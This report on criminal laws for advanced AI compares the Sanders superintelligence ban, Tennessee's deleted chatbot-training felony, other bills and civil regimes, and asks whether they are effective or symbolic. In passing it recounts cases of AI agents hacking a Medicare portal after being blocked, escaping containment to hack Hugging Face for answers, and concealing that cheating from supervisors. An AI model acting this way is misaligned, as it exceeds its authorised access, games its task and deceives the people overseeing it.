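# When criminal laws on advanced AI reduce harm and when they are mainly symbolic

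## Background: criminal offences and the risks of advanced AI

A criminal offence is conduct that a state forbids and punishes, such as theft or murder. Legislators also create offences for new technologies, and in 2026 members of the US Congress proposed new ones for people who build or run powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced that September, would punish anyone who builds a "superintelligent" system with up to 20 years in prison, according to Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*. A law of this kind may prevent harm, or it may do little except show that its sponsors are worried, and it can be hard to tell which when the legislature votes.

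### What makes an offence criminal

A prosecutor must prove each element of an offence. Guidance on Australia's criminal code from the country's Attorney-General's Department divides these into physical elements and fault elements. A physical element is the prohibited conduct, its result or the circumstances around it. For hacking, it is access to a computer without permission. A fault element, also called the mental element or *mens rea*, is the accused person's state of mind, which can be intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Every offence has at least one physical element. Most also have a fault element, but some impose strict liability, which means the prosecutor need not prove one.

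Suppose an engineer releases an AI model that a stranger then uses to break into a bank. The engineer may have wanted the break-in (intention), been sure it would happen (knowledge), seen a serious risk and gone ahead anyway (recklessness), or skipped a check that any careful engineer would have made (negligence). The conduct is the same in all four cases, so whether a court can convict the engineer depends on which mental state the statute requires. Much of the argument over AI offences is about which one that should be.

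Criminal law is only one way a state can respond. Suppose a company's AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital can bring a civil case for compensation, and in most common-law courts it wins if its account is more likely than not to be true. A regulator can take administrative action, such as fining the company or withdrawing its licence, often without going to court first. A prosecutor can bring a criminal case, but must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

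The higher standard of proof in criminal cases reflects the consequences of conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, criminal punishment is meant to leave the offender worse off, whereas civil damages are meant to repair the victim's loss and can succeed even if the defendant ends up no poorer than before. A conviction also creates a record, which can prevent the person from entering some professions, travelling abroad, or getting housing or insurance. Even before sentencing, a court that convicts someone condemns them by declaring that their conduct reflects badly on them, which a finding of civil liability does not do on its own.

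Criminalising an activity also gives police powers that private parties do not have. Police may arrest, search and monitor suspects, detain them for questioning, and use reasonable force to stop a crime that is about to happen. Once a legislature makes it a crime to build a certain kind of AI system, police can in principle stop the work before anyone is harmed. That power could matter even if the threat of prison deterred nobody.

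The lines between criminal, civil and administrative law are not always clear. Civil courts sometimes punish defendants through exemplary damages. The criminal lawyer Jareborg points out in *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)* that administrative fees in Sweden are often heavier than criminal fines, although the procedural safeguards are weaker. Since a company cannot go to prison, a criminal fine against it differs from a regulator's fine mostly in the blame and the record that come with it, and the regulator's fine may well be larger.

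### The harms at issue

Some of the harms that legislators have in mind are existing crimes committed with AI, and fraud is the best counted of these. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Report for 2025 had a section on AI for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million. Those losses are about 4 per cent of the report's total. Both figures are probably too low, because AI-enabled scams work best on people who never find out that AI was involved. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists methods such as cloned voices, fake profiles and forged identity documents.

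*Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes a case in which AI agents appear to have supplied much of the skill that the attacker lacked. The most serious misuse concern is weapons, especially the possibility that a model could help someone without training make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Stoll reports that Sanders's office compares its proposed penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

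Other harms have no human criminal behind them. *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* (Patrick, 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set an AI agent to gather information on public medical spending. When the agent was blocked from some of the data, it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare portal, which nobody had asked it to do. Patrick adds that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot go to jail.

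Loss of control is the extreme version of the same problem, in which systems become so capable that people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The closest precedent came to light in July 2026. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to the assignment they were working on. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. People regained control, so the episode falls well short of the feared outcome, but escape and concealment would both be part of that outcome. Anthropic, Meta and Google have each also disclosed that their models hacked outside organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *Autonomous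 AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

### Three families of AI offence

Legislators can aim a criminal law at people at different stages between the laboratory and the victim, and the differences are important enough to name.

User offences punish people who use AI systems to do harm, such as a fraudster who clones someone's voice or an amateur who uses AI agents to hack.

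Developer offences punish people or companies whose systems help to cause harm, whether or not they wanted it. They cover firms that run their own agents as well as firms that sell models to others. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) describes one example, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would extend the main US hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

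Building bans punish the creation of a kind of system, even if no harm follows. The clearest example is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from his office, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach the human level.

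The number of possible offenders falls sharply along this list. Anyone with an internet connection can commit a user offence, while only a few companies have the money and computing power to breach a ban on building the most capable systems. The evidence also differs. In a user case the victim and the damage are usually evident, whereas a breach of a building ban may have no victim, and the court would have to decide what the system could do.

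### Effective compared with what

A new offence is effective if it leads to less harm than existing law would. Existing offences can cover conduct involving AI without mentioning it, so the benefit of a new offence is limited to preventing harm that existing law would not. Any harm the new offence causes, such as driving careful researchers out of useful work, must be subtracted from that benefit.

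In the United States, a new offence of "hacking with the aid of artificial intelligence" would overlap with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which already makes unauthorised access to computers a federal crime. Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that a human hacker would almost certainly face charges under the Act, and that a criminal group that sent a bot to do the work could too. Existing penalties for hacking can be substantial. *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026), a US Department of Justice announcement of a case with no stated connection to AI, reports that in September 2026 a former soldier aged 22 received 70 months in prison and an order to repay $294,978 for conspiring to hack telecommunications companies and extort them.

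Japanese law could cover a case of suspected AI misuse without an AI-specific offence. Police detained a 15-year-old whom they suspect of using ChatGPT to write software for an attack that deleted more than 46,000 customer accounts at the film company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The charge is obstruction of business, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026).

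So a special offence of AI-assisted hacking would not cover any conduct or people that existing law doesn't already cover. It might still reduce hacking by lengthening sentences, making prosecution easier, drawing more police attention or sending a clearer public message, but each of these claims needs its own evidence. Convictions under the new offence would not provide it, because prosecutors might have won the same cases under the old one.

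A hacking charge is harder to prove when no human told the AI agent to hack anyone, because US prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But that replacement also changes the legal question, because the employee would have known what the company did not. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the current statute.

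Some lawyers think the gap is narrower than that. Elimu Kajunju, a technology attorney, argued in the same article that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that by the third or fourth incident the industry knows what its agents can do. This argument is reasonable for recklessness but weaker for knowledge, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is not the same as knowing of a particular break-in. In the ABC News story, the security executive Jack Nelson made a comparison with an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, but that owner is also careless or reckless and does not intend the mauling. Carelessness about access is not enough for an offence under the current statute. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. By mid-October 2026, Mills had reported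 an inquiry by California's attorney general but no criminal charges.

A developer offence could therefore let courts convict people or companies that they cannot easily convict now. It is unclear whether this would lead to fewer rogue agents. Bailey doubted that an amendment would help, and companies already risk civil suits, regulatory action and embarrassment over the same incidents.

### The last resort principle

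Those other pressures bring in a second comparison, with measures that are not criminal. Many European criminal lawyers hold that the state should use criminal law only where milder means fail, a principle known as last resort or *ultima ratio*. In Jareborg's sketch of the order of preference, the state starts from a presumption that it will not interfere. If it has to, it should try support, insurance and licensing before coercion, and if coercion needs sanctions, those of private law may be preferable to administrative ones. Prison comes last because it is the most intrusive thing a state ordinarily does to people who break its laws, and because it expresses severe censure.

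He acknowledges that the principle has limited influence. He calls it a matter of "legislative ethics" rather than constitutional law, and observes that legislators often turn to criminal law first, partly because a new crime has no obvious immediate budgetary cost.

Jareborg wrote about crime in general, but two of his arguments apply closely to AI. He argues that an offence is less necessary when the possible offenders are few and easy to identify, because the state can then supervise them individually. This describes the companies that train the most capable models fairly well, which counts in favour of licensing and inspecting them rather than prosecuting them. He also lists signs that an offence will be inefficient: a tiny risk of detection, a definition that is hard to apply, and elements that are hard to prove. Anonymous hackers abroad are hard to detect, "superintelligence" is hard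 to define, and a developer's state of mind is hard to prove.

Canato (2025) argues in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that so many people design, train, sell and use an AI system that it is often impossible to prove any one of them guilty beyond reasonable doubt, a difficulty known as the responsibility gap. Punishing whoever is at hand then risks being merely symbolic and leaving the design flaw in place. Canato would rather hold organisations strictly liable, outside criminal law, when they breach safety standards.

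In *Applying Ultima Ratio*, the American philosopher Husak is sceptical of the last-resort test for criminal law. The test compares a world where only a criminal offence discourages some conduct with one where only non-criminal measures do, and the offence is dropped if the second world does just as well. Husak objects that this leaves out a third world with both, which will usually have the least harm. Self-defence classes reduce rape, for example, but nobody concludes that rape should stop being a crime. He grants that the advantage of combining the two is a conjecture that needs evidence. He also argues that if criminal law exists partly to condemn, milder measures can hardly replace it, since a modern state has no other way to condemn so forcefully.

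Husak's third world is the right one to examine for AI because it is the one legislators propose. The Sanders bill pairs its ban with a new federal regulator and a process of model review, so the useful question is what the offence adds once the regulator exists, and what drawbacks it has. Jareborg would criminalise the gravest wrongs, such as murder and torture, despite doubts about usefulness. A defender of bans could draw on this, but it is a stretch to class building a risky machine with those wrongs, since he ranks the breach of a safety rule, a more distant step towards harm, as less blameworthy than harm itself.

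The evidence on whether these offences reduce harm is indirect, because nobody can observe the same society both with and without a given law. Jareborg thinks it impossible in practice to check afterwards whether a particular offence was needed, and most of the AI offences under discussion are still bills. Comparing the texts of the offences with existing law shows how far they overlap. Legal theory supplies tests for symbolic laws and objections to punishing risk, and deterrence theory sets out the conditions a threat must meet to deter. Statistical studies have compared countries before and after they adopted cybercrime laws, and researchers have measured changes in online crime after particular police operations. Enforcement records show how many offenders the police catch. For offences that mention AI by name, the longest experience so far is with AI-made sexual images. The nearest precedents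 for bans on building advanced AI are the criminal laws on nuclear, biological and genetic work.

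## What the AI offences in statutes and bills say

The wording of an offence determines whom it applies to, how precisely it defines the forbidden conduct and what state of mind a prosecutor must prove. From these a reader can usually infer who would be able to notice a breach. The wording cannot show whether the offence changes anyone's behaviour, and very few AI offences have become law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm last updated on 3 August, contains one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. Nearly all the other criminal provisions are bills and announcements, and one is a felony that the legislature removed from a bill it was considering.

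### The federal ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 without publishing its text. Axios noted that day that nobody outside had seen the full wording, and the sponsors called it "forthcoming legislation" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They introduced the bill on 23 September, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate. The full text differs from the September summary on points that would matter a good deal to a defendant.

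The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system that shows one of several "precursor" traits. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also immediately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. Companies could then develop or sell such systems only under a charter that the department had granted them. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

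Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". According to the summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, both penalties apply to attempted and completed breaches of either the pause or the permanent ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports more cautiously that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases".

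The summary gave no mental element, but the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason. On that reading, a prosecutor would not have to show that a laboratory meant to build superintelligence or knew that it had.

That choice makes sense because a laboratory finds out much of what a model can do only after training it, so a rule that required knowledge would excuse any firm that trained first and tested later. But a person can only be reckless about a particular risk, so the laboratory must be able to tell what it is risking, which depends on the definition.

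### Defining superintelligence in a criminal text

A system is illegal if it meets either of the definition's two parts. One part concerns general ability. In the 3 September summary, a system met this part if it could match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks. The bar is higher in the 23 September text, as Stan describes it, because the system must outperform humans in most domains or tasks.

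On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have offered Brockman's remark to a jury as something close to an admission. That argument would be weaker under the bill's wording, which requires AI to do more than equal human reasoning.

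None of the published descriptions of the definition specifies which humans a system must outperform. Suppose a system beats the average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 and the best specialist at 30. It would be superintelligent if compared with the average adult, and its makers would risk 20 years in prison, but it would be lawful if compared with specialists. Deciding whether a system outperforms humans at "most" cognitive tasks also requires a list of those tasks, and there is no agreed list. Excellence at mathematics counts for little if mathematics is one domain among twenty, but a drafter who divides it into fifty tasks gets a different answer about the same system.

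Test results also depend on the test conditions. A model may fail a task on one attempt but succeed when it has software tools, more time or several copies of itself to work with. A company could honestly report the failure while a prosecution expert reports the success.

The other half of the definition, in Stan's description, covers any system that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The September summary gave the example of overthrowing or undermining the US government. This half is clearer than the first but harder to prove, because nobody can test whether a system would succeed. A court would have to infer the ability from lesser ones, such as skill at hacking or persuasion, and the jury would hear experts disagree about whether those skills together were enough. It is hard to see how a prosecutor could prove this beyond reasonable doubt for any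 system that had not already attempted such a plan.

The bill addresses these difficulties by listing precursor traits, which are easier to observe than superintelligence itself. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment.

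The list makes the offence easier to prove and also much wider. Reason points out that the sponsors attributed two of the traits to models already on the market, saying in their September press release that today's systems "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the leading laboratories would be in breach on the day the law took effect, and the press release would make it hard for them to plead ignorance.

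"Greatly accelerate" is also unclear. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason grants that whether a doubling is "great" is debatable, but observes that "automate" has no such qualifier. Neither term specifies how much of the research a machine must do, so "automate" could cover a chatbot that writes a tenth of a laboratory's code.

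American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. In 2015 the US Supreme Court did this to a clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act, which lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of a typical burglary, for example, or to decide how much risk was too much. The phrase "could lead to" is open to the same objection. But the Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A prosecution based on one of the six named traits would therefore be harder to challenge for vagueness than one based on an unlisted trait, because the named traits concern an actual system.

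A defender of the bill could also reply that it is aimed mainly at rich companies with lawyers, and that once the department exists, these companies could ask it before they build. The defender could add that requiring recklessness protects engineers who had no idea of the danger, and that a company can design a system to fall just outside a precise definition.

The temporary pause is the most clearly defined offence in the bill, while the scope of the permanent ban, the bill's main purpose, is the least certain. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, and engineers can estimate it in advance from the chips used and the training time. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses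 systemic risk. However, a count of operations doesn't measure danger. As training methods improve, a developer can reach a given ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold while many harmless ones sit above it.

### Who could break the ban, and who would notice

The bill as introduced reaches beyond the handful of companies that a ban on building superintelligence seems to address. The earlier comparison between user offences and building bans relied on that narrower reading. "Possess" could cover someone who downloads a model with freely available weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if that model can deceive humans. "Fund" could cover an investor. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a prosecutor would be unlikely to start with hobbyists. But on Reason's account, the wording would not exempt small defendants.

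The new department would do most of the detecting. According to the summary, it would monitor the most capable systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it might tell a company to remove a forbidden trait from its model before anyone considered prosecution. The pause would begin immediately, but the department that could check on it would still be hiring.

Companies may be slow to notice trouble on their own premises. The sponsors complain in their press release that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach in which its agents got out. An outside inspector would usually know less than the company. Employees are a better source of information. Cappelletti reports that several people at leading laboratories endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer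 at Google DeepMind. People who hold such views and work close to the training runs would be the most likely to report a breach, provided the law protected them.

The bill relies on diplomacy abroad. It would require the department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the summary adds export controls. A US prosecutor could do little to a laboratory in Shenzhen with no American staff, money or customers. Casar has heard this objection from people in the technology industry, some of whom oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

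Cappelletti gives the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the bill and asked for something more measured. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar is already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Its drafters would have to define that term, which Reason found appears once in the present bill without a definition.

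### Tennessee's deleted felony

Tennessee came nearer to making AI training a crime, or at least its legislature got further with the attempt. Senator Becky Massey filed Senate Bill 1493 in December 2025, with Representative Littleton's House Bill 1455 as its companion. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) would have made it a felony to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things:

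- encourage or support suicide
- encourage or support criminal homicide
- provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation
- develop an emotional relationship with a person or act as a companion
- pose as a licensed mental health or healthcare professional
- behave like a sentient human, so that a user might feel able to befriend it
- urge people to cut themselves off from family, friends or caregivers, or to hand over financial or other sensitive information
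- simulate a human being, including in appearance or voice

The offence applied to both individuals and companies. It was a Class A felony, Tennessee's most serious class below first-degree murder. Class A felonies carry 15 to 60 years in prison under the state's sentencing law. Victims could also sue for their actual losses or a flat $150,000, plus punitive damages, and a court could order a company to stop operating the AI until the company had retrained it.

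The Tennessee bill was plainer than the federal one because a prosecutor would not have had to measure an AI system's intelligence. But the mental element it required did not fit the harm well. Hardly anybody trains a chatbot in order to encourage suicide. When a chatbot does encourage it, this is usually because a company trained the system to be agreeable and it went along with a desperate user. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, the state's advisory commission on intergovernmental relations, says that even developers do not always know how a chatbot will respond, and that safeguards fail both by themselves and when users get round them. It is not obvious that a company in that position "knowingly" trained a chatbot to encourage suicide.

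"Knowingly" can also be read more broadly. Under Tennessee's criminal code, a person knowingly causes a result when aware that the conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. A firm with millions of users might be reasonably certain that a few conversations will end in serious harm. TACIR paraphrases the offence broadly, as training an AI in a way that "might cause" one of several harms. But the bill prohibited training an AI *to* do these things, which reads more naturally as requiring the developer to aim for those results. A judge could have accepted either reading, and defendants facing decades in prison would have had a strong argument for the narrower one.

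The word "knowingly" would have been no obstacle under the other clauses, because companies do knowingly train chatbots to converse like people and respond with warmth. National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) complained that the bill would turn routine design features into felonies, since voice modes had been standard for more than two years and about 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. It also objected that the original developer cannot control firms that adapt a model after its release. The article is advocacy, but the bill's text supports its complaint about routine features. The offence would have been easier to use against products that millions of people like than against the harm that prompted it.

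Violations would have been fairly easy to detect. Anyone in Tennessee could check whether a chatbot sounded human, and in a suicide case relatives often have the conversation logs. The $150,000 would have given them a reason to bring a case. Enforcement across state lines would have been harder, because the offence was training, which companies mostly do in other states. Prosecutors would have had to argue that Tennessee could punish conduct elsewhere because of its effects in Tennessee. National Law Review expected the opposite problem, that companies would withdraw or weaken their products nationwide to avoid liability in one state.

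The Tennessee legislature removed the felony from SB 1493 before passing the bill. On 23 April 2026 the Senate voted 27 to 0 to replace the entire bill with an advisory council on AI, which was to report by the end of the year. Later that day the House voted 88 to 0 to replace the council with an instruction to TACIR to study the subject. The Senate accepted the House version by 26 to 4. Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026) records the amendments, and the vote counts are from FastDemocracy (2026). The governor signed the bill on 22 May, and it became Public Chapter 1066, which contains no offence. TACIR plans to put its final report to the commission in January 2027.

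The legislature did not simply prefer milder tools. TACIR notes that another bill of the session, which would have required developers to write safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general, failed altogether. One narrow measure, Public Chapter 647, did pass. It forbids an AI chatbot to present itself as a qualified mental health professional, which overlaps with one of the eight items on Massey's list.

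### Crimes that chatbots assist

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and the head of the state's law enforcement department, Mark Glass, proposed criminal sanctions for companies whose chatbots "facilitate or commit crimes" in Florida. Companies could face heavy fines, court monitoring and suspension of business in the state, according to WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026).

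The announcement left out the mental element, and nearly everything depends on it. A chatbot cannot be the defendant, so the company must be, and the legislature has to decide what the company must have known. If it need not have known anything, a firm could be guilty because its chatbot explained locks to a burglar who said he was a locksmith. If it must have known that its product was giving criminals real help and left it running, the offence would be much fairer but would probably produce few cases until somebody had warned the company. Police could easily find breaches under either version, since they could come across the chat logs while investigating the original crime.

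A regulator or a civil court could also impose the listed sanctions, but not the criminal label. Florida would gain a conviction and the investigative powers that go with one.

A Kentucky lawmaker's proposal is meant to ensure that people cannot escape criminal responsibility merely because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). In most cases they already cannot. For example, someone who uses a program to write the letters for a fraud is still guilty of fraud, just as they would be if they had hired a typist.

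In a rarer case, a user tells an AI agent to make money and the agent, unprompted, defrauds a pensioner. The user's defence is that he never intended fraud, and the proposed rule that "the AI did it" is no excuse would not supply the missing intention. To convict him, Kentucky would need to create a new offence, such as recklessly deploying an agent, which is a far bigger step than ruling out an excuse.

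Several bills in Congress also address users. Steptoe lists the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise the penalties for existing financial crimes when they are committed with AI, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit digital impersonation with intent to defraud. Both were at the introduction stage in early August 2026. The second bill has a clearer mental element than most of the texts covered here. Unusually, it also deals directly with offenders abroad, through cooperation with foreign police.

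### Laws that rely on money and orders

Other legislators have written duties for the same companies without prison penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act is the most direct comparison with the Sanders bill because both respond to the same July incident. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the act, a bill by Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

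The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. Steinhauser's group supports this bill, though it would not endorse the superintelligence ban.

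To aid detection, companies would have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. The listed penalties are all civil, but existing federal law punishes knowingly lying to a federal agency with up to five years in prison. A company executive who falsified an incident report could therefore go to prison even without an AI offence.

Senator Hawley's S. 2938, from September 2025, would require developers to give the government information about their systems and bar them from deploying without complying. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation. Its penalty clause requires no particular state of mind and provides no prison term. Most of these texts set a maximum fine instead of a minimum. The minimum would stop a court from imposing a token amount.

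Two enacted state laws follow the same pattern, and neither makes it a crime to build or release a dangerous model. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to report critical safety incidents. The largest must also publish safety frameworks. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

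The EU's AI Act sets higher fines, of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, with lower maximums for other breaches. It also has the longest reach, since it applies to companies outside the Union that put AI systems on the European market. The Act itself contains no prison sentences, but it leaves member states to write the rules on penalties for many breaches, so a national parliament can add a criminal offence.

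Three federal proposals from late 2026 also put regulation first. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That liability would cover the hospital-hacking case, where no human intended the break-in, because it wouldn't require proof of a guilty mind.

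The table compares the main texts. A dash means that the published description does not settle the point.

| Text and latest status | Forbidden act and addressee | Mental element | Penalty | Who would notice a breach | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493): bill, November 2026 | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait; breach of the pause | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years; dissolution of companies | New federal department; employees | Treaties, export controls |
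| Tennessee SB 1493 as filed: felony deleted, 23 April 2026 | Any person or company that trains AI for one of eight aims | Knowledge | Class A felony; civil damages | Users, relatives, police | Doubtful for training in other states |
| Tennessee SB 1493 as enacted: law, 22 May 2026 | None; orders a study | None | None | Not applicable | None |
| Florida proposal: announced 8 September 2026 | Companies whose chatbots facilitate or commit crimes | — | Fines, court monitoring, suspension of business | Police investigating the original crime | Crimes within Florida |
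| Kentucky proposal: reported 18 September 2026 | People who use AI to commit crimes | — | — | Victims and police | — |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act: bill, August 2026 | People who commit financial crimes with AI | — | Higher than for the same crime without AI | Victims and police | — |
| AI Kill Switch Act: bill, July 2026 | Large developers that cannot or will not shut down a model | — | Civil, up to $20 million a day | Company reports to Homeland Security | — |
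| Hawley's S. 2938: bill, September 2025 | Developers that withhold information or deploy without complying | None in the penalty clause | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Federal evaluation programme | Covers foreign commerce |
| California SB 53: law, September 2025 | Frontier developers that breach safety and reporting duties | Not a criminal offence | Civil, up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports, employees | — |
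| New York RAISE Act: law, December 2025 | Large frontier developers that breach safety and reporting duties | Not a criminal offence | Civil, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Incident reports | — |
| EU AI Act: law, in force since August 2024 | Companies that sell or use AI in prohibited or non-compliant ways | Not a criminal offence in the Act | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | EU and national regulators | Foreign companies selling in the EU |
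| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts: proposals, 4 December 2026 | Frontier developers | — | Power to block models; liability to third parties in SAFE AI | Regulator in the Commerce Department | — |

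## What legal theorists mean by symbolic criminal law

Parts of the Tennessee felony and of the superintelligence ban would be hard to enforce. People who call such offences "symbolic" make the stronger complaint that they would do more for the legislature, or for public feeling, than for anyone they promise to protect. Lawyers in Germany and Scandinavia have tried to make that complaint precise enough to check against a statute. Much of their thinking goes back to two older studies, one of housemaids in Oslo and one of the American campaign against alcohol.

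### The housemaid law and Prohibition

In December 1948 Norway passed a law on the working conditions of housemaids. It generally limited the working day to ten hours, gave maids regular time off on Sundays and on one weekday, required employers to pay for overtime, and let either side insist on a written contract. In 1950, when the law was about a year old, Vilhelm Aubert, Torstein Eckhoff and Knut Sveri had 221 maids and 218 housewives in Oslo interviewed to find out whether it had changed anything.

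In about half of the households the maid still worked more than ten hours a day. A fifth of the maids had no fixed Sunday off, and only a small minority of households had a written contract. *Lovers virkning*, a chapter from a Norwegian thesis on how to study the effects of laws, also reports that eighteen per cent of those interviewed had never heard of the law and that a third of the maids could not name any of its provisions. People who knew the law behaved much like those who did not. Six years later Eckhoff led a similar survey in Bergen, Trondheim and Stavanger and found much the same, though this time people who knew the rules followed them somewhat more often.

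The team's explanation was that both sides could vote for the law because its text appeared to protect maids, which satisfied supporters, but had no effective means of enforcement, which satisfied opponents.

The study has weaknesses. Its interviewers asked each maid 165 questions and each housewife 136, most of them open-ended, and *Lovers virkning* criticises the researchers for going straight from the statute to the questionnaire without a plan in between. A more basic problem is that a breach rate measured after a law passes does not show how much the law changed behaviour. If three quarters of maids had worked more than ten hours a day in 1947, a later rate of one half would be a modest success.

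In *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), a study of the temperance movement, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, was partly a contest over status. The movement's sober, mostly Protestant supporters wanted the state to recognise their way of life as the respectable one. Schwitters (2016), in *How Law Matters*, cites Gusfield for the point that rival groups are often eager to see the norms they cherish in legislation. Schwitters adds that people who support a harsh penalty to show where they stand will not change their minds when evidence shows it doesn't work.

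Unlike the housemaid law, Prohibition was enforced, if unevenly, and many people went to prison. Weak enforcement is therefore a common sign of a symbolic law but not a necessary one.

### Hassemer's definition

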